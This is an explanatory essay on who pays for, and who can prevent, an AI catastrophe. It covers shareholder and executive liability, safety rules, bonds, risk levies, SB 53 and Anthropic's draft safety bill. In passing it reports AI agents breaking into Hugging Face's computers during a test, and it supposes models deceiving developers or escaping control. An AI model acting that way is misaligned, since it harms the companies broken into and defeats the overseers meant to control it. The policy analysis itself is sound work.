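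Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, addresses the problem of many hands by requiring each bank to record in advance which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. Regulators can fine or ban a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that part, and the bank may not pay the manager's fine. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved to a new computer system that locked many customers out of their accounts. Regulators later fined its former chief information officer £81,620. An AI developer could similarly make one executive responsible for isolating test systems and another for releases.

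A company can also take back past pay. American stock exchanges require listed companies to recover bonuses that executives received because of mistakes in the accounts, even if the executives did nothing wrong, and companies are not allowed to reimburse them. The rule doesn't cover bonuses earned by taking a safety risk. British banks must be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years, including after serious failures of risk management. Holding back part of executives' pay for several years is simpler, because the company doesn't have to recover money they have already spent.

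### Who would pay at an AI company?

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. At that price it was worth about $1.5 trillion, including shares it had promised but not yet issued, according to The Tech Portal. Suppose an accident later left $300 billion of damages that the company could not pay. Under the proportional rule, shareholders would owe 20 cents for every dollar their shares were worth at the offering price. The founders' holdings in the table come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and include some stock options.

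| Shareholder | Value of shares at $83 | Share of the $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google, each | More than $100 billion | More than $20 billion |
| The seven co-founders together | About $141 billion | About $28 billion |
| Dario Amodei alone | About $20 billion | About $4 billion |
| Someone with $1,000 of shares | $1,000 | $200 |

Amazon and Google could pay, and so could most small investors. The founders might struggle to, since a disaster would destroy much of the value of their Anthropic shares. Victims could still collect most of the shortfall, provided the share price stayed high until shortly before the accident. That would make proportional liability more practical for a leading AI company than for the poorly funded firms that Hansmann and Kraakman worried about.

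Shareholders other than the founders would owe about 91% of the shortfall but could never outvote the founders. The founders own roughly 9% of the shares but have 50.1% of the votes on general matters, through a company they set up for the purpose. A separate trust elects four of the seven directors, though thezvi points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The other shareholders could sell their shares, but a falling share price threatens the founders less because investors can't remove them.

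LoPucki would instead make whoever controls a company liable for its torts, usually in a single lawsuit. At Anthropic that might mean the founders, who would then have a strong reason to be careful. But even their combined fortune before the accident would cover less than half of the $300 billion, and victims would collect more under the proportional rule.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. This duty helps directors defend spending money on safety when shareholders would rather keep it. It doesn't help accident victims recover money, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it. After the share sale, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe, according to Hindustan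 Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Public shareholders can't vote him out, whether or not he keeps that promise.

Hansmann and Kraakman, Glynn and LoPucki wrote about companies in general. An early version of California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill, tried to make AI executives personally answerable by requiring a senior officer of each developer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. That would have punished lying about safety rather than causing a disaster. The bill's sponsor removed the criminal penalty, and the governor vetoed the bill. Florida's suit against Sam Altman and the criminal provisions of the Hawley-Murphy bill also target wrongdoing by individuals or developers, not damages that a bankrupt company leaves unpaid.

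The share offerings of 2026 make shareholder liability both more useful and harder to enact. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, raised $85.7 billion in an offering that began in June. Under the proportional rule, victims of its AI models could claim part of Musk's fortune, which limited liability now protects. But Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for ordinary investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), and funds that track the Nasdaq-100 may soon have to buy its shares. A legislature that made shareholders liable would therefore expose pension savers as well as billionaires to claims.

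## What can be required of developers before an accident?

Before an accident, a government can order a developer to take precautions, make it deposit money as security, or charge it every year for the risk it creates. Claims against shareholders and executives begin only after people have been hurt.

### When rules work better than lawsuits

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

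Companies usually know more than regulators about their own activities, which favours liability over regulation. AI developers see their models' test results first and employ most of the experts. But a government may know more about who is trying to misuse a model, for example from its intelligence agencies. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, notes that regulation can correct for companies' carelessness when they underestimate a danger the regulator knows about.

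How well the threat of a lawsuit deters a developer depends on the size of the possible accident. OpenAI or Anthropic could pay for $1 billion of harm, so the threat should influence them. Neither could count on being able to pay for $500 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit that large should have less influence than its size suggests. A safety rule works the same way whether or not the company could pay.

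Harm also doesn't always lead to a lawsuit. Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI over the July break-in, and the victims of a cyberattack may never learn whose model carried it out. A regulator can act without waiting for a victim to come forward.

Lawsuits are usually a less costly way to enforce care than regulation. Shavell (2012) explains in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that courts check whether a company was careful only if harm occurs, while regulators also have to check companies that never hurt anyone. This advantage matters less for frontier AI because there are so few developers to inspect. The hypothetical firm's $1 billion precaution leaves society $1.5 billion a year better off, so an agency that cost $200 million a year would pay for itself several times over if it got just that firm to take the precaution.

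Shavell concluded that liability suits most ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health and the environment need direct rules. A possible AI catastrophe fits with those serious hazards on all of his criteria except knowledge.

### Why Shavell would use both

Shavell's model extends the basic formula for a firm's costs. A firm that faces only lawsuits expects to pay

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

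A firm takes too little care if victims are not certain to sue successfully, or if the harm from an accident would exceed what the firm owns. But more dangerous firms still take more care than less dangerous ones, up to the point where the harm would exceed what they own.

A regulator can force firms to be careful, but it can't see how dangerous each one is, so it sets a single standard that suits the average firm. That standard is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous ones.

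Suppose that alongside the invented firm there is a less dangerous one, whose worst accident would do $100 billion of harm, and that victims win only half their cases. A cheap precaution costs $0.1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident by 0.15 percentage points. The $1 billion precaution cuts it by another 0.5 percentage points. Both firms should take the cheap precaution, but only the more dangerous firm should take the expensive one. The table shows what society gains each year, compared with no precautions.

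| | Both firms can pay in full | Each firm owns $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits alone | $2.15 billion | Nothing |
| A rule requiring both precautions | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| A rule requiring the cheap precaution, plus lawsuits | $2.2 billion | $0.7 billion |

If the firms can pay damages, the best policy is a modest rule backed by lawsuits. The rule makes the neighbour take at least the cheap precaution, which it would otherwise skip, and the threat of damages makes the invented firm do more than the rule requires. This is why Shavell generally favours using both, with a lower standard than a regulator would set if there were no lawsuits.

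If the firms own too little, lawsuits no longer lead any of them to exceed the standard, and the regulator should return to the strict rule. Shavell finds that adding liability has no advantage in this case, at least for deterrence. So a government can leave more to the courts when developers could pay for an accident, but it has to write stricter rules for accidents they couldn't pay for.

### Making companies put money down first

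A government can demand a bond like the ones that oil companies post for their wells. The company may deposit cash and get it back when the work is finished, or buy a surety bond from an insurer or bank. If the company then fails to do the work, the insurer or bank pays and tries to recover the money from the company. While the company is solvent, a surety bond therefore creates less moral hazard than ordinary insurance, under which the insurer bears the loss.

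The Hamilton Project (2023), an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, recommends requiring companies that frack for natural gas to post bonds. Regulators can't watch thousands of sites, and the methods change too quickly for them to write a rule for every risk. The companies understand the risks better, and they have a reason to use that knowledge if they want their bonds back.

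Some of the best evidence on bonds comes from Texas, where a June 2001 law required all oil and gas producers to have one. Each producer had to comply when its yearly licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months and producers couldn't change them, so for a year some producers had bonds while otherwise similar ones did not yet need them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this staggered introduction as a natural experiment.

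Many small producers left the industry. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* estimates that the requirement raised the yearly exit rate by about 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of roughly 10%. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left in the year the rule arrived, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%.

| Outcome | Change after the bond requirement |
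|---|---|
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of producers | Down about 5% |
| Wells orphaned by departing producers, per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules | Down about 24% |
| Well blowouts, for each active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% with Louisiana as a comparison |

The number of wells orphaned by departing producers fell from about 16 a month to about three. Large companies took over much of the small producers' business. In the year the rule took effect, 13% of the better leases held by the smallest 60% of producers changed hands, compared with 4% in the surrounding years. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), surety premiums depended partly on a driller's safety record, and the small drillers with the worst records left the market. Large drillers' violations barely changed.

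The environmental results are less certain than the finding that companies exited, because they mostly compare Texas before and after the law. Boomhower checked the state's other new oil and gas rules from 2001 and 2002 and found them mainly procedural. Blowouts in Texas also fell relative to those in Louisiana, which had no such law, so a national trend doesn't explain the whole drop. But the blowout figures cover whole states, so they don't show which companies became safer.

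The bonds changed behaviour but did not cover the full cost of clean-up. A Texas company with 100 wells or more needs a bond of only $250,000, or at most $2,500 per well, while plugging a well costs $20,000 to $40,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that bonds covered a sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the state must still plug six wells abandoned by Heritage Standard, a small company that filed for bankruptcy in 2010 after the state had ordered it to clean up polluted groundwater near Midland.

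Such small bonds probably worked because most of the companies were small. About 60% of Texas producers had revenue below $250,000 a year, so even a modest premium mattered to them, as did a surety's refusal to deal with them. A bond would have to be billions of dollars to matter as much to a frontier AI developer. Bonds can also shut out good companies, because a surety has to investigate each applicant and charges for doing so. Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, found that American rules of this kind, despite their faults, significantly improve deterrence and the recovery of clean-up costs.

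An oil company knows that it will have to plug its wells one day, but an AI developer will probably never cause a catastrophe. If the invented firm lost its bond only after a $500 billion accident, the bond would have to exceed $200 billion to make the precaution worth paying for. But the government could take the bond whenever an inspector finds the precaution missing. If inspectors caught a careless firm in half of all years, a $5 billion bond would cost it $2.5 billion a year on average, more than the $1 billion it saves by skipping the precaution. A firm with $20 billion can afford a bond of that size. However, the government has to know which precaution to look for, as it does when it regulates directly.

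### A yearly charge for the risk

A government that doesn't know which precautions to require can instead charge companies for the risk they create. Under a risk levy, a company pays each year for the expected harm from its activity, whether or not an accident happens. Unlike a state insurer's fee, the levy doesn't buy the company any insurance cover.

For the invented firm, the levy is $5 billion a year without the precaution and $2.5 billion with it. Like a state insurer's risk-based fee, this reduction makes the precaution worth taking, and the firm then pays the full social cost of $3.5 billion a year. Its assets matter much less than in a lawsuit, because it needs enough income to pay $2.5 billion a year, not $500 billion at once.

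The weakness of a levy is that the regulator has to estimate the probability of an accident. The table shows what happens if that estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

| Regulator's estimate of the yearly chance | Levy without the precaution | Levy with the precaution | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, ten times too low | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | Skips the precaution |
| 1%, correct | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | Takes the precaution |
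| 10%, ten times too high | $50 billion | $25 billion | Closes, unless it earns more than $26 billion a year |

An estimate that is too low leaves the public almost as exposed as before, while overestimating can destroy a useful technology. For example, if the firm's activity were worth $10 billion a year, society would gain $6.5 billion a year from letting it continue with the precaution, but the levy would shut it down.

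The firm still takes the precaution if the estimate is too low, as long as it is at least 40% of the true figure. However, experts disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe by much more than that. The levy also falls only for precautions the regulator recognises, so a developer that invents a new safety method gets no reduction until the regulator accepts that it works.

### A proposal to price dangerous experiments

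In 2012, several groups of scientists reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. They hoped to improve vaccines and disease monitoring, but critics feared that the virus might escape and start a pandemic. The US government suspended funding for such experiments and commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to study their risks and benefits. Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents but could only describe the benefits in words, so nobody could calculate whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

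In *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) proposed adding the expected harm to the price of each research project. Suppose a $1 million experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a pandemic that would do $10 trillion of harm. Its price would then be $11 million. If a safer method cut the chance to one in 100 million, the price would fall to $1.1 million. Scientists on the funding committee would still decide which projects deserved money, but they would now count the risk to the public as part of each project's price.

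There are two ways to set the price. Under the first, the law makes laboratories strictly liable and requires them to buy insurance, and the premium becomes part of the grant. Insurers would have a reason to estimate the risk accurately, but they might refuse to cover it, since a bad pandemic could bankrupt even the largest insurer. The proposal therefore caps liability. Under the second, a public body estimates the risk and collects a payment equal to the expected harm. This also works when nobody could trace the disaster to a particular laboratory, for example if terrorists copied a published method. But no insurer would lose money if the estimate were wrong, so politicians may push it up or down.

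A British case shows why a victim's right to sue may not be enough. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a research site at Pirbright in southern England because of badly maintained drains. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, point out that nobody could recover damages because no particular party could be proved negligent. Governments paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business, and shoppers paid more for food.

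Farquhar and colleagues worry that laboratories might hide accidents if reporting one raised the price they pay. They suggest ignoring recent accidents when setting the price, or forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a report. Either measure would protect reporting, but the price would no longer reflect some of the best evidence about which laboratories are careless.

Pielke later supported the insurance version in *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, which proposes allowing risky pandemic research only if private insurers are willing to cover it. A charge of this kind would be easier to justify for AI in one respect. Under the 2016 proposal, governments would increase research budgets so that the charge doesn't reduce the total amount of science, whereas a commercial developer keeps the profit from its risk and can pay the charge out of that.

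### Duties to test, report and stop

Lawmakers have mostly preferred to give AI developers specific duties, which can include testing their models for dangerous abilities, letting outsiders check the results and reporting incidents. These duties also make it harder for a developer that fears lawsuits to avoid looking for flaws.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. They write the plan themselves and can change it if they publish their reasons. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, a thousandth of what the invented firm saves by skipping its precaution for a year.

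SB 53 also requires incident reports, but it defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but not in a test designed to provoke deception. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and began in a test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under this law.

Anthropic's draft federal bill goes further. The framework behind it would cover companies that train very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the US Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

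Under the bill described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the developer could choose and pay its evaluator, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. That condition prevents an outright bribe, but an evaluator could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

The White House accord of September 2026 is much weaker than either. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but President Trump called these promises only "morally binding". The head of his AI task force, Jay Clayton, has said the government must make sure the companies act on them, and the task force is considering whether to require incident reports, MeriTalk reported.

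| | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's draft bill | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of very large models, with most duties for those above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of very large models with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | The six companies that signed |
| Independent audit | Not required | Required | Promised |
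| Who can stop a model | Nobody | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Nobody |
| Effect on lawsuits | No protection for developers that comply | State common law on liability kept | None |

### Who should be able to halt a model, and when?

Under Anthropic's draft, a judge could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that would leave over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or do damage worth over $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. SB 53 uses similar figures to define a catastrophic risk.

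According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, critics consider this threshold high and point out that the draft comes from a company it would regulate. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had offered. But he thinks it is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. One argument for a high threshold is that a shutdown harms every customer of a model, so officials should not order one over a minor fault.

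Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents disclosed so far did $1 billion of damage or caused widespread deaths. This doesn't prove that the draft's threshold is too high, because the threshold applies to what a model might do next, and a harmless break-in could be evidence of a much larger danger.

The word "imminent" may restrict the government more than the $1 billion does. The hypothetical firm's technology has a 1% chance each year of doing $500 billion of harm, so the chance in any one month is less than 0.1%. A judge might well decide that the harm was not imminent and refuse to stop an activity with an expected harm of $5 billion a year. Danger that builds slowly could stay outside the law until it was too late for a court to act.

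The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. In June 2026 the government had already used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. If the draft became law, officials might need a judge's permission to do that again. Anthropic has a reason to want that protection, since the Trump administration had also banned it from the Pentagon in February. A judge could stop a president from punishing a company he disliked. But an AI agent that has already escaped can do a lot of damage before a court holds a hearing.

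The draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so whether giving up the state laws is a fair exchange depends on how strong the federal law is. Congressional Democrats have resisted such proposals.

### Should following the rules protect a developer in court?

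In most American negligence cases, a company can use its compliance with safety rules as evidence that it was careful, but the jury may still decide it should have done more. Some proposals would give developers firmer protection. California's SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given the developer of a certified model a defence against claims for injury and property damage.

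The argument for such a defence is that courts make mistakes and that fear of an unpredictable verdict can stop companies from offering useful products. A developer that knows in advance what the law expects can plan for it.

Shavell's model provides the argument against making compliance a complete defence. In the earlier example, the best policy was a rule requiring the cheap precaution, with lawsuits to make the more dangerous firm do more. If obeying the rule were a complete defence, the invented firm would take only the cheap precaution, and society would lose the $1.5 billion a year that the expensive one is worth. A complete defence therefore makes sense only if the rule already requires every precaution worth taking, which is unlikely for a technology that changes every few months. Developers would also gain more from each weakness in the rules, so they would have a stronger reason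 to lobby for one.

A smaller reward would avoid most of this damage. For example, a developer that complied could be exempt from punitive damages but still liable for the harm it caused.

### A rule for every rival

A rule that binds every competitor also removes the disadvantage of being the only careful firm, so the two hypothetical firms would both end the race better off.

A rule requiring a precaution works only if breaking it is expensive. A firm with $20 billion that secretly skipped the precaution would save $1 billion a year, take $3 billion from its rival and add only $100 million to the damages it expects to pay. A fine of $1 million would not deter it. The power to suspend a model might, because a company with revenue of $65 billion a year would lose about $3.7 billion in three weeks without sales.

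Rules can also fail because companies influence whoever writes or enforces them, which economists call regulatory capture. *Modeling the Choice Between Regulation and Liability in Terms of Social Welfare* compares regulation that firms can capture with a system that makes a firm's lenders or insurers liable for its accidents. Which is better depends partly on how badly the firms bias the regulator and how much precautions reduce the chance of an accident. AI developers are unusually well placed to influence their regulators. They have money, the government wants them to stay ahead of China, and one of them has drafted its own bill. The draft may still be good, but legislators need their own experts to judge it.

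Few experts can assess AI models. A regulator that can't match AI companies' salaries will depend on those companies to explain what their models do, and its rules may address older dangers but miss new ones. Rules about what chatbots are allowed to say, for instance, would not have stopped agents from breaking into another company's computers. Outside evaluators may help, but only if they can say no to the companies that hire them.

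Developers below the size limits are exempt from the rules. This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, and today's most capable models cost far more to train than such companies can afford. But as methods improve, a smaller developer may be able to build models next year that only the largest developers can build now.

A foreign developer can also escape such requirements. A government can make companies obey its rules before they sell in its market, as many do for cars and medicines, and those rules apply to any foreign rival that wants to sell there. They don't apply to a company that sells only in its own country, or to one that publishes a model abroad for anyone to download. Pathogen research has the same difficulty. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open which country should receive the payment for a global risk, and how the system would deal with an accident abroad.
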